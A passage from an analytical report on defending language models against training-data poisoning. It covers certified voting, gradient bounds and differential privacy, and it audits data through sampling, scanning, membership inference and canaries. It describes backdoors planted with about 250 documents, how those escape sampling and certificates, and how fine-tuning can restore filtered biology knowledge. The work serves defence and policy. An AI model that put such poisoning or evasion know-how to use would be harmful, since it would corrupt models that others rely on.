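Stability is often stricter than necessary. It prohibits even harmless changes, such as Larkfield's assistant beginning a reply with "Certainly" instead of "Of course". Validity allows that change but still prohibits the assistant from sending a payment to the attacker's account.

The two properties can give very different budgets for the same vote. Suppose 20 models choose the next word, with 8 votes for "Certainly", 7 for "Sure", 5 for "Yes" and none for the attacker's word. "Certainly" leads by one vote, so the output is not stable against even one change. But the attacker's word has to overtake all three rivals, and it needs five changed votes just to tie with them. Taking three votes from "Certainly" and two from "Sure" would leave all four words with 5 votes. The output is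 therefore valid for k = 4.

Ghitu and Wicker tested this on agents that must choose and call the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter open model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agents produce a different valid tool call. The highest possible figure with 500 models is about 250, so the models were almost unanimous on a typical request.

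Combining 500 copies of the model reduced both speed and accuracy. The combined system chose the right tool 67% of the time, much better than the 40% the model achieved without fine-tuning, but about a third of its calls were still wrong, and a wrong call can also have a large certificate. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, because the copies ran one after another. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require much more hardware. A lighter version, which fine-tuned only the last three layers of each copy, was about six times faster, but its accuracy fell to 54% and its median budget to 163.

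Results for preference training were weaker. Ghitu and Wicker used 20 models, so they could certify stability against at most nine changes. Against nine changes, the basic vote guaranteed the first token for 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. On average, the guaranteed part of an answer was at most half a token long. The validity guarantee weakened less. Even with nine changes, the attacker could not make the models produce more than about eight or nine tokens of a chosen harmful answer.

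In practice, voting did better than the certificates guaranteed. The researchers ran a known attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far beyond the budget of nine. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the 20 voting models. This is good evidence that voting helps, but the test covered only one family of attacks, and a cleverer attacker might do better. Unlike these results, the certificate holds against every attack within the budget.

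All these certificates cover only the 50,000 fine-tuning examples, which leaves a large gap because the 500 models began as copies of the same pretrained model. If somebody had planted a backdoor in the pretraining data, all 500 copies could have inherited it. They might then all have voted for the attacker's tool call, and the calculation would have produced a near-perfect certificate. The median of 249 is only coincidentally close to the 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. It does not show that the defence almost matches the attack, because those documents were in the pretraining data, where this certificate offers no protection.

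### The same method for pretraining

To close the gap, a developer would have to split the pretraining data as well. The largest dataset in the poisoning experiments has 260 billion tokens. For a budget of k = 250, the lead must be at least 2 × 250 + 1 = 501 votes, so Larkfield would need at least 501 models, and with exactly 501, all of them would have to agree. Each would get about 0.52 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, about one five-hundredth as many as the full dataset could support.

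Unanimity is also a generous assumption. The table shows what happens when some of the models prefer a single rival answer.

| Share of models that agree | Models needed for k = 250 | Tokens for each model | Parameters for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 501 | 519 million | 26 million |
| 90% | 627 | 415 million | 21 million |
| 75% | 1,002 | 259 million | 13 million |
| 60% | 2,505 | 104 million | 5 million |

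Models this small produce poor text. They would also often predict different next words, since ordinary prose can usually continue in several ways, so many outputs would get no useful certificate.

More data would help, because the poisoning budget stays at 250 while the dataset grows. Splitting the 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens of the largest K2-Horizon model among 501 models would give each about 30 billion tokens, which would suit a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Models of that size are usable for simple tasks, but K2-Horizon has about 375 billion parameters. The smaller models could not replace a frontier model, even by voting together, because voting cannot supply knowledge or skills that most of them lack.

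Training 501 small models on separate parts of the data takes far less computing than training one large model on all of it. The main obstacle is instead that frontier models get their abilities from training on an enormous dataset as a whole, while the certificate requires that each model be trained on only a small fraction of it. If the lethal dose conjecture carries over to text generation, no other defence could avoid this problem entirely. A skill that takes nearly the whole dataset to learn would have an N/n close to one, so almost any amount of well-aimed poison could destroy it.

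### Following every training step

Two other approaches keep a single model trained on all the data. (There are more variants for classifiers. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, for instance, combine random samples of the data with random noise and average the resulting predictions.)

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for bounding every model that an attacker could have produced. In ordinary training, each weight has one value at a time, which changes slightly with each batch of examples. With this method, the developer also keeps a range for each weight, which must contain every value the weight could have if an attacker had changed up to n examples in each batch.

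At the start, each range is a single point. For each batch, the developer works out how far every example could push each weight, given the ranges so far. It assumes that the n examples that could do the most harm are poisoned and widens the ranges accordingly. If the attacker can add arbitrary examples, the developer must cap each example's influence, because a single extreme example could otherwise move a weight any distance. After the last batch, the developer checks whether every model within the final ranges gives the same answer to a question. If so, no attack within the budget could have changed that answer.

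This approach has advantages over voting. The developer ends up with one model, answers take no longer than usual, and in most of the experiments the calculation took less than twice as long as ordinary training. The certificate is sound, so unsafe answers are never certified as safe. But it is incomplete, meaning that a failure to certify an answer does not show that an attack exists.

The ranges quickly become too wide to be useful. At every step, the method assumes the worst case for each weight separately, even though no single set of poisoned examples could cause them all at once. Each step also starts from the previous step's ranges and widens them further. Sosnin and colleagues found that the bounds got looser as networks became wider or deeper, and that useful results often required larger batches or shorter training than usual.

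Their experiments therefore used small networks. One predicted household electricity use with a single layer of 50 artificial neurons. Another, which predicted steering angles for a self-driving car, had several layers, but the bounds covered only the fine-tuning of the last few. In a comparison on handwritten digits with flipped labels, the method never beat a vote of 3,000 models. The budget also applies to each batch, so n = 5 means up to five bad examples in every batch rather than five in the whole dataset.

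*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version that uses more exact optimisation methods to get tighter ranges. This should make the approach usable on larger models, but frontier models are still far too large for it, because they have hundreds of billions of weights in many layers and the errors accumulate over a very long training run.

### Differential privacy

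Differential privacy was invented to protect people whose records are in a dataset. It limits how much any one record can affect the result of a calculation, so the result reveals little about any one person. The same property limits how much an attacker can change the result by planting one record. Rose and Oprea trace the use of differential privacy as a certified defence against poisoning to work published in 2019.

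The formal definition compares two datasets, A and B, that differ in one example. Let P(A) be the chance that training on A produces a model with some property, such as a backdoor, and P(B) the chance for B. Training is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every property,

P(A) ≤ e^ε × P(B) + δ.

Here e is about 2.718, ε (epsilon) sets how much one example can affect the result, and δ (delta) allows a small probability of failure. When ε is near zero and δ is tiny, adding or removing an example hardly changes the probability of any outcome.

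Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's influence on the weights in each training batch, then adding random noise to mask the effect of any one example. More noise gives a smaller ε but a worse model.

If an attacker controls k examples, the developer can apply the definition of differential privacy k times, changing one example at a time to get from the poisoned dataset to the clean one. Each step multiplies the bound by e^ε, so after k steps the factor is e^(kε). The δ terms accumulate at a similar rate. The bound therefore weakens exponentially with the number of examples the attacker controls.

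*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) provides the best example for language models. A team at Google trained a one-billion-parameter model with differential privacy from the start of pretraining. At release, it was the largest open-weight language model trained this way. The guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose that a clean training run would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain dangerous behaviour. The table shows the highest chance that the formula allows after an attacker plants k sequences.

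| Planted sequences (k) | Factor e^(2k) | Highest chance of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | About 7 in a million |
| 3 | 403 | About 0.04% |
| 6 | 163,000 | About 16% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | No limit, since the bound exceeds 100% |
| 250 | About 10²¹⁷ | No limit |

A lower starting chance helps only a little. Even if a clean run would never produce the behaviour, the accumulated δ terms alone exceed 100% at 13 sequences. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens, enough to fill 410 sequences. To keep the factor below 100 for an attack of that size, ε would have to be about 0.011, nearly 180 times smaller than VaultGemma's. Researchers have found tighter bounds on the effect of several examples, so the simple formula overstates the danger, but the overstatement would have to be enormous for the guarantee to cover 410 sequences.

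VaultGemma's present guarantee already makes it considerably less useful. Sinha and colleagues compare its usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. On one test of factual knowledge it scored 11%, while a non-private Gemma model of the same size scored 40%. A much smaller ε would require either much more noise or far larger batches, which take more computation.

The guarantee is much better suited to its original purpose of protecting privacy. A person whose details appear in one sequence gets real protection, since k is one and the factor is only 7.4. When the researchers prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training passages, it never reproduced the rest, whereas every earlier non-private Gemma model did so at a measurable rate. Repetition weakens the protection, because the guarantee treats each copy of a sequence separately and the data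 mixture could include the same document up to seven times. A law on personal data could reasonably require differential privacy in some settings, but at this scale it currently guarantees no protection against an attacker with hundreds of documents.

### Nobody can observe k

Every certificate in this field, even one with a strong bound, depends on the assumption that the attacker changed at most k examples, which a regulator would find difficult to verify. Larkfield can calculate how many changed examples its model withstands, but it cannot measure how many an attacker actually changed. A planted document can read like ordinary prose, and a random sample would almost certainly miss 250 documents among billions.

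If the law let developers choose k, Larkfield could publish a mathematically valid certificate for k = 4, and nobody could show that the assumption was too optimistic until somebody discovered a larger attack. If the law fixed k at 250, no known method would let a developer meet the requirement when pretraining a frontier model. The choice of 250 would also be arbitrary, because it was enough for one simple backdoor in one set of experiments, and a determined attacker could plant many more.

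A regulator might try to estimate k from what an attack would cost. Carlini and colleagues estimate that $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. If the regulator set k at the number of examples a criminal could afford to poison, k would be far larger than any certificate covers for a model of useful size.

Counting sources instead of examples may be more promising. In the voting method, Larkfield could assign every page from the same web domain to the same part of the data. An attacker who controlled one domain could then corrupt only one model, however many pages the domain contained, and k would be the number of hostile domains. This number is somewhat easier to reason about, because domains have registered owners and prices. But attackers can also post on other people's websites, so one person with a program for posting comments could reach thousands of domains.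 *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) investigates this route into pretraining data. Splitting the data by domain would also leave each model as short of data as before.

An assumed limit on how many examples an attacker can poison is easiest to defend for fine-tuning data that a developer buys. Suppose Larkfield orders 50,000 examples from 250 contractors, and each contract allows at most 200. A single dishonest contractor could plant at most 200 examples. In the experiment by Ghitu and Wicker, the median tool call withstood 248 changes. An output that withstands that many would be the same as if the dishonest contractor had delivered nothing. An auditor could check the limit against contracts and delivery records, but would still have to assume that no contractors were working together, since two could plant 400 examples, and that nobody inside Larkfield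 had altered the files after delivery.

No such records exist for the open web. The EU AI Act's rule on data poisoning does not set a value of k. Lawmakers could add one, but for web data they would have no evidence that real attackers stay below it.

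## Data audits and what sampling can show

An auditor who has no basis for assuming a limit on the number of planted documents can search for them instead. She can also search for pirated books, pathogen protocols and anything else a government wants to keep out of training data. What her search establishes depends on what she can access and how much of it she can examine.

### Process, data and model

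A process audit examines the developer's policies, contracts and logs. At Larkfield, an auditor might check that the company has a rule against pirated books, that its engineers ran the filter the rule requires, and that the publishers' contracts match the licences in the manifest. She can do all this without opening a training document, which makes the audit cheap, but Larkfield itself wrote most of the records she is checking.

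In a data audit, the auditor examines the training data itself, either by reading a sample or by running software over the whole collection. She may find things that no record mentions, such as a poisoned page that Larkfield's engineers never noticed, but only if they are in the files Larkfield gives her.

In an outside audit, the auditor gives the finished model a text and infers from its response whether the text was in the training data. This is by far the least reliable of the three methods, but it is the only one available to a novelist with no access to Larkfield's files, and it could in principle expose a book that Larkfield left off its manifest.

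### What a clean sample shows

Nobody can read a frontier model's training data in full, so a human reader has to work from a random sample. Suppose a share p of the documents is bad. The chance that one randomly drawn document is good is 1 − p, and the chance that all n documents in a sample are good is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n.

If an auditor finds nothing bad in a random sample of n documents, she can be 95% confident that the bad share of the collection is below 3/n, because a larger share would have produced a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This limit hardly depends on the size of the whole collection.

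The formula assumes that every document had the same chance of selection, so Larkfield must not choose the sample. If Larkfield has published the root of a hash tree and the number of entries, the auditor can pick positions at random, and Larkfield can't swap an embarrassing document for a harmless one. Larkfield could still have left the embarrassing document out of the tree.

### China's pass marks

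China has put numbers on this kind of check. Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets out safety requirements for generative AI services, mainly those that could sway public opinion. An appendix describes two tests of the training data:

- a person examines at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% must pass;
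- software such as keyword lists and classifiers checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass.

An item fails if it contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which covers 29 types of risk, including subversion, obscenity, age discrimination and intellectual property infringement.

The 96% pass mark weakens the guarantee much more than the sample size does. It allows 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000. A developer that barely passes has shown, with 95% confidence, that less than about 4.6% of its data is bad. In a collection of 155 million documents, that could be 7 million bad documents. If the true share were 4%, the developer would pass about half the time. A sample of 4,000 with no bad items would show, with the same confidence, that less than 0.075% of the data is bad, or about 116,000 documents.

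The standard also limits bad content in each source, which can be a web domain, a supplier or an open dataset. Providers must sample a source before and after collecting from it, and must reject it if more than 5% of the content is bad. An attacker could hide 250 bad pages on a website with 5,000 pages and stay within the limit.

The assessor also checks the provider's process. She reviews at least a tenth of the records of these source tests, looks at contracts for purchased data and interviews the person in charge of intellectual property. For data that the provider collected itself, she draws at least 1,000 items to see whether each has a collection record, then checks 100 of them for material whose owners had forbidden collection. All 100 must pass. By the 3/n formula, passing shows that less than about 3% of the self-collected data came from owners who had refused. For Larkfield, 3%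 of 155 million web pages would be more than 4 million pages.

These tests are reasonable for keeping common kinds of unwanted material rare. They do not support a claim that such material is absent, even for the 29 listed risks. The appendix is also only "for reference", and providers can run the tests themselves. The standard's translators at Georgetown University consider it unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are.

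### Looking for 250 documents

Poisoned documents are much too rare for the Chinese tests to measure. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor. Souly and colleagues put the average length of a poisoned document at 1,680 tokens. If the clean documents were about as long, the dataset held about 155 million documents, and about one in 620,000 was poisoned.

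| Documents sampled | Limit on the bad share if the sample is clean (95% confidence) | Chance of drawing at least one of the 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 15% |
| 1.9 million | 0.00016% | 95% |

Reading 1.9 million documents at five minutes each would take one person nearly 80 working years. A frontier developer could afford to hire 80 readers for a year, but frontier datasets are much larger. K2-Horizon's pretraining data contains 15.1 trillion tokens. By the same calculation, that is about 9 billion documents, and the auditor would have to read about 108 million of them.

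The auditor must also recognise a poisoned document when she draws one. If she recognises only half of them, her limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n, and she needs twice the sample to restore the original limit. Each document in the gibberish experiment began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then hundreds of random tokens. She would notice the random tokens but might well take the document for a broken web page, which is common. The best clue would be the same phrase in two such documents, but even with 1.9 million draws, she would have only about an 80% chance of drawing two. A better-disguised attack would be harder to notice. Some data can also pass traits to a model while looking clean to every reader.

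China's software test could sample poisoned documents without recognising them. A random tenth of the data would contain about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, and the chance that it contained none is negligible. But a keyword list for obscenity and subversion is unlikely to flag gibberish. Even if the software flagged all 25, they would be far too few to bring the pass rate below 98%.

### The audit of LAION-5B

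An auditor with some idea of where the bad material is can do much better than random sampling. The best-documented example is *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), which searched the LAION-5B dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION-5B is a public list of about 5.8 billion image links with captions, which the German non-profit LAION compiled from a web crawl. Developers used part of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

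Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, could not legally search for child sexual abuse images by looking at them. He described his method in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). He started with the links that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be unsafe and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with known abuse material. PhotoDNA uses perceptual hashes, which, unlike ordinary hashes, stay similar when someone resizes or slightly alters an image. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may lawfully view such images, checked the matches.

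LAION-5B comes with a mathematical representation of each image, which Thiel then used to search for entries that resembled the confirmed ones. This gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. He also used a classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn to look for abuse images that were not yet in any database. Finally, he compared the exact hashes in LAION's files with a list from NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation.

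The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). It found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside bodies validated 1,008 (404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*). Thiel thought this was an undercount. About 30% of the links he checked were already dead, and his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

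A targeted search like this gives a minimum count but no maximum. Because Thiel chose the entries for being suspicious, he could not apply the 3/n formula to the other 5.8 billion. But a random sample would have found very little. LAION later counted 2,236 suspect links, so 32 million random entries would have included about 12 of them, and 4,000 would almost certainly have included none.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once. The Stanford report called on people who had built training sets from it to delete them or have them cleaned (Fortune (2023)), and recommended that distributors withdraw models trained on it where feasible. By September 2024, the start-up Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face (PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024)). The removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded.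 Thiel estimated that probably thousands of models were based on that version.

When it cleaned the dataset, LAION (2024) removed tens of millions of other entries along with the suspect links, so that nobody could identify those links and find the images by comparing the two versions. The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, has 5.5 billion entries. To find the suspect links, LAION used 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, plus 3,114 from Thiel. It could match them without downloading any images because it already had a hash of each one, calculated in 2023 as a defence against data poisoning.

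LAION describes the 2,236 links as an upper bound and says this refutes claims that there were many thousands. But the bound covers only material that the two organisations already knew about, as LAION acknowledges, and the image hashes it used match only exact copies. By LAION's own figures, the organisations' 16.2 million hashes produced at most 1,147 of the 2,236 matches, so nearly half came only from Thiel's much shorter list. A new or slightly altered image that Thiel had also missed would still be in the dataset. LAION has better support for its claim that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead.

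Thiel could do this work only because LAION had published its data. But publishing a dataset does not ensure that anyone checks it. NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors, had been available for download since June 2019 when the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined it in 2025. The centre found more than 120 images of identified or known victims. By then, more than 250 academic works had used or cited the dataset (404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*).

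### Scanning everything

Software can check every document in a collection, which removes sampling error, but it still misses some bad documents and flags some good ones.

Suppose Larkfield has a classifier that catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand. It runs the classifier on 155 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. The classifier flags 225 of the poisoned documents and about 155,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 700 is poisoned. Larkfield can delete all the flagged documents, losing 0.1% of its data, or pay people to review them. The classifier misses only 25 poisoned documents, and the gibberish backdoor failed even with 100. On these figures, scanning is a much better defence than reading a sample.

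The 90% is the weak point, because Larkfield can measure it only on poisoned documents it already has. The 3/n formula applies here too. If the classifier catches all of 300 test examples, Larkfield can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar documents, but an attacker will try to write different ones. If an attacker writes 250 documents to the same pattern and the classifier misses one, it will probably miss most of the others too. A scan that finds nothing therefore supports a claim such as "no document matched these lists or scored above this threshold on this classifier". Larkfield could prove this claim, and a regulator could repeat the scan, but the claim is much weaker than "no document is poisoned".

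Amazon's scans for child abuse images show that a low threshold can produce many false positives. The company reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items from its AI training data in 2025 and said it removed them before training (Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026)). It had compared the files with a database of known material. A spokesperson said it used "an over-inclusive threshold", which led to a high percentage of false positives (The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026)).

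That choice is sensible for a company that wants clean data but less helpful to the people who receive the reports. NCMEC counted 1.1 million reports from Amazon AI Services in 2025 and found no information in them that it could act on. Child safety officials complained that Amazon had not revealed where the material came from. A provenance record for each file would have shown the source, at least for pages from the company's own crawler. A law that requires scanning should probably also require companies to report the source of each match.

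### Inferring the data from the model

Membership inference means trying to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied it as a threat to privacy, since a hospital's model might reveal who had been a patient there. Copyright owners have since become interested in using it to detect whether developers trained on their work.

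With a language model, the tester usually measures the probability the model assigns to each token of a document, given the tokens before it. Training on a document raises these probabilities, so high values suggest that the model was trained on it. But any model will assign high probabilities to a press release full of stock phrases. The tester therefore has to know what probabilities the same model would have assigned if the developer had left the document out of the training data.

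*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody outside the company can know the false-positive rate of a test for whether a commercial model trained on a particular work. A novelist who accuses Larkfield has to show that this rate is low, meaning that her test would rarely flag a model that had not trained on her book. To measure the rate, she would have to train versions of Larkfield's model without the book and see how often the test flagged them, but she has neither the data nor the money to do that. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for this retraining, and the paper rejects them all.

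One way to test whether a model was trained on a book is to compare the probability it assigns to the book's text with the probabilities it assigns to books published after its training. The newer books differ in other ways, such as mentioning later events, so the model may assign them lower probabilities even if the older book wasn't in its training data. Comparing texts from just before and just after the training cut-off date reduces this problem, but the developer may have collected that kind of text years earlier or updated the model since. Few authors have published close enough to the cut-off date to use this comparison.

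A cleverer substitute is an unpublished draft, which the developer cannot have had. Zhang and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that this can still fail. In it, J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A developer removes every extract from the Harry Potter books from its data and trains a model on the rest of the web. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the Leo Osborne version, because its training data includes reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

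A recent experiment included the comparison model that outsiders lack. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. They then compared the resulting model with the institute's own, which was trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions.

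Even with this near-perfect comparison, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents caught only 3.8% of the new documents used once in training. If a group of authors ran that test on 10,000 books, 100 of which the developer had used, it would correctly flag about 4 and wrongly flag 99. A better scoring method with a separate threshold for each type of source raised the share caught to 31.4%. Tests with no comparison model did little better than guessing.

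The experiment also supports the Harry Potter argument. The model assigned higher probability even to scientific papers that the team never inserted, because it had trained on similar papers. This increase was nearly twice as large as the additional increase from inserting a paper. Someone who only compared the two models' scores could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the papers left out were in the training data.

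The results were much better for collections. With 13 matched pairs, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would detect the use of a collection 80% of the time. Reaching that rate took 14 pairs with a comparison model that the institute had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with only the published version of the model from before that training stage. A regulator could order a developer to hand over such an earlier version, which developers routinely save. The pairs are harder to obtain, since half the documents must be ones the developer certainly did not use. A newspaper could create them by withholding a random selection of its articles, but an author with one book cannot. The experiment covered only one small model. Repetition made detection much easier, and the test caught most papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times.

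All this assumes a developer that isn't trying to hide anything. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) considered a developer that has another model paraphrase the books before training. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on paraphrased text and ran nine membership tests with the original wording. The tests performed much worse, although some signal remained in certain settings. The model still kept the underlying knowledge. Rewriting data with a model is also a normal way to produce synthetic text, so a developer could defeat the tests unintentionally.

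### Planted markers

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that avoid the missing comparison. The neatest is a marker, or canary, that the owner chooses at random and plants in a document before anyone collects it. A news site might add a random nine-digit number to the hidden code of an article. Later, a tester gets the model to score that number and 999 other random ones. If the model did not train on the article, the planted number is no different from the rest, and its chance of coming first is one in a thousand. In general, if there are M equally likely markers and the tester accuses the developer only when the real one ranks among the top r, then

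false-positive rate ≤ r/M.

The owner doesn't need to know what other data the developer used or how it trained the model. She has to show that she chose the marker at random beforehand, which she could do by publishing a commitment to it. Nobody else can have copied the marker, because the model could then have learned it from another page.

Markers can show that a developer used the data, but not that it didn't. If testing doesn't detect the number in the model, the developer may have skipped the page, stripped out the hidden text during cleaning, or trained on it once without leaving a detectable trace. Repeating the marker across many pages would make the last of these less likely.

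A watermark spreads the signal through the text. The owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one of them. A model trained on the text picks up some of that preference. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected the preference when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. Watermarking suits text that a model has written or rewritten better than it suits a novel. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, adds that owners must embed watermarks in advance and that developers can remove them.

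The third kind of evidence is verbatim extraction, in which the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. The prompt has so many plausible continuations that chance is not a credible explanation for the match. Of the three kinds, only this one is available to an author who planted nothing, but it works only on passages the model has memorised.

The Commission could plant markers on websites whose robots.txt files exclude AI crawlers, then have its evaluators, who can get access to the weights, test the next generation of models for them. A positive result would be strong evidence that a crawler had ignored the file. It would not establish whose crawler it was, because the developer might have got the page from a public dataset.

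### Inspection in court

Courts have relied on direct evidence much more than on inference. In the 2025 case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was lawful. Ertan and colleagues point out that he relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. The same record showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. The judge did not excuse the downloads, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. No test of the model could have established those downloads, since a company can keep a book in its library without training on it.

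Plaintiffs have also inspected training data itself. OpenAI and several authors suing it agreed in 2024 that the authors' lawyers could examine the data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI gave the newspaper's side virtual machines for searching the data. The newspaper's lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased some of their results, apparently by accident. OpenAI disputed their account.

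Inspection of this kind shows whether a particular work is in the files, which the public summaries do not, and it keeps the developer's data private. A regulator could use the same arrangement, preferably on machines that the developer's engineers cannot alter. But the lawyers were looking for known texts that belonged to their clients, which is far easier than finding an unknown attacker's documents. They could also search only the data that OpenAI made available, and had to rely on the company's legal duty to disclose the rest.

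## Whether properties of the data carry over to the model

An inspection can establish that a particular book is in Larkfield's files. A government worried about pathogens wants to know what the finished model can do. Suppose an audit showed beyond doubt that the training data contained no pathogen protocols. To conclude that the model cannot give useful help with a pathogen, the government would still need four premises:

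1. The filter removed the text that teaches the dangerous skill, and not just text that mentions it.
2. The model cannot work out the skill from the text that remains.
3. Nobody supplies the missing knowledge later, by training the model further or by putting the information in a prompt.
4. Training data changes a model's behaviour only through content that a reader or a classifier could recognise.

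Experiments with filtered data partly support the first and third premises but hardly test the second. The fourth is false for at least some kinds of data.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model got unfiltered data. For the others, the team dropped every pretraining document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist biology vocabulary, or 8.4% of the documents. In the final stage, on 50 billion tokens of selected text, a strict filter removed 9.4% and a milder one, which used a classifier to keep harmless documents, removed 5%. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

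The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. A model can score 46% just by always choosing the longest answer, so the team also had the models rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They largely kept their general knowledge. The accompanying post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, mentions only a slight drop on a broad knowledge test, and only with the strict filter.

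Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. It answered 30.8% of questions about such weapons correctly, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data, and did not do significantly worse on ordinary tests. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the knowledge that the test could detect. But the unfiltered model knew little about these weapons, and the result may not carry over to a model that knows much more.

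Chen and colleagues' comparison of filters is more useful to a regulator. They first tested several classifiers on sample documents written by a language model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a set of instructions scored best. But when they added it as a second check on a cheaper classifier, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the samples. A regulator who approved filters by their test scores could have approved one that didn't lower the model's score on weapons questions.

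A filter that works on whole documents can also miss useful fragments. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was only about 1/30. The token filter slightly weakened the model in biology, the permitted subject closest to medicine, and had no noticeable effect in other fields.

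Filtering worked better on larger models within that range, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that any classifier misses. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and even small increases in its error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can lower the classifier's threshold to catch more, but the filter then also removes more useful text, a trade-off that *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls inevitable.

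None of this tests whether a strong model could work out a procedure missing from its training data. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are less than a fiftieth of the size of the largest K2-Horizon model, and O'Brien and colleagues say their models are not competitive even with others of the same size. They also tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what a person would need to make a pathogen. A frontier model with a good grasp of general virology might reinvent a technique it has never read about, though a small model probably would not.

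### Knowledge that arrives later

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of specialist biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after initial training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid those added safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

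Even an attack of that size took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily run it for longer. They expect the data to be the main obstacle, because the research group that made WMDP spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. That expense would deter an amateur much more than a government.

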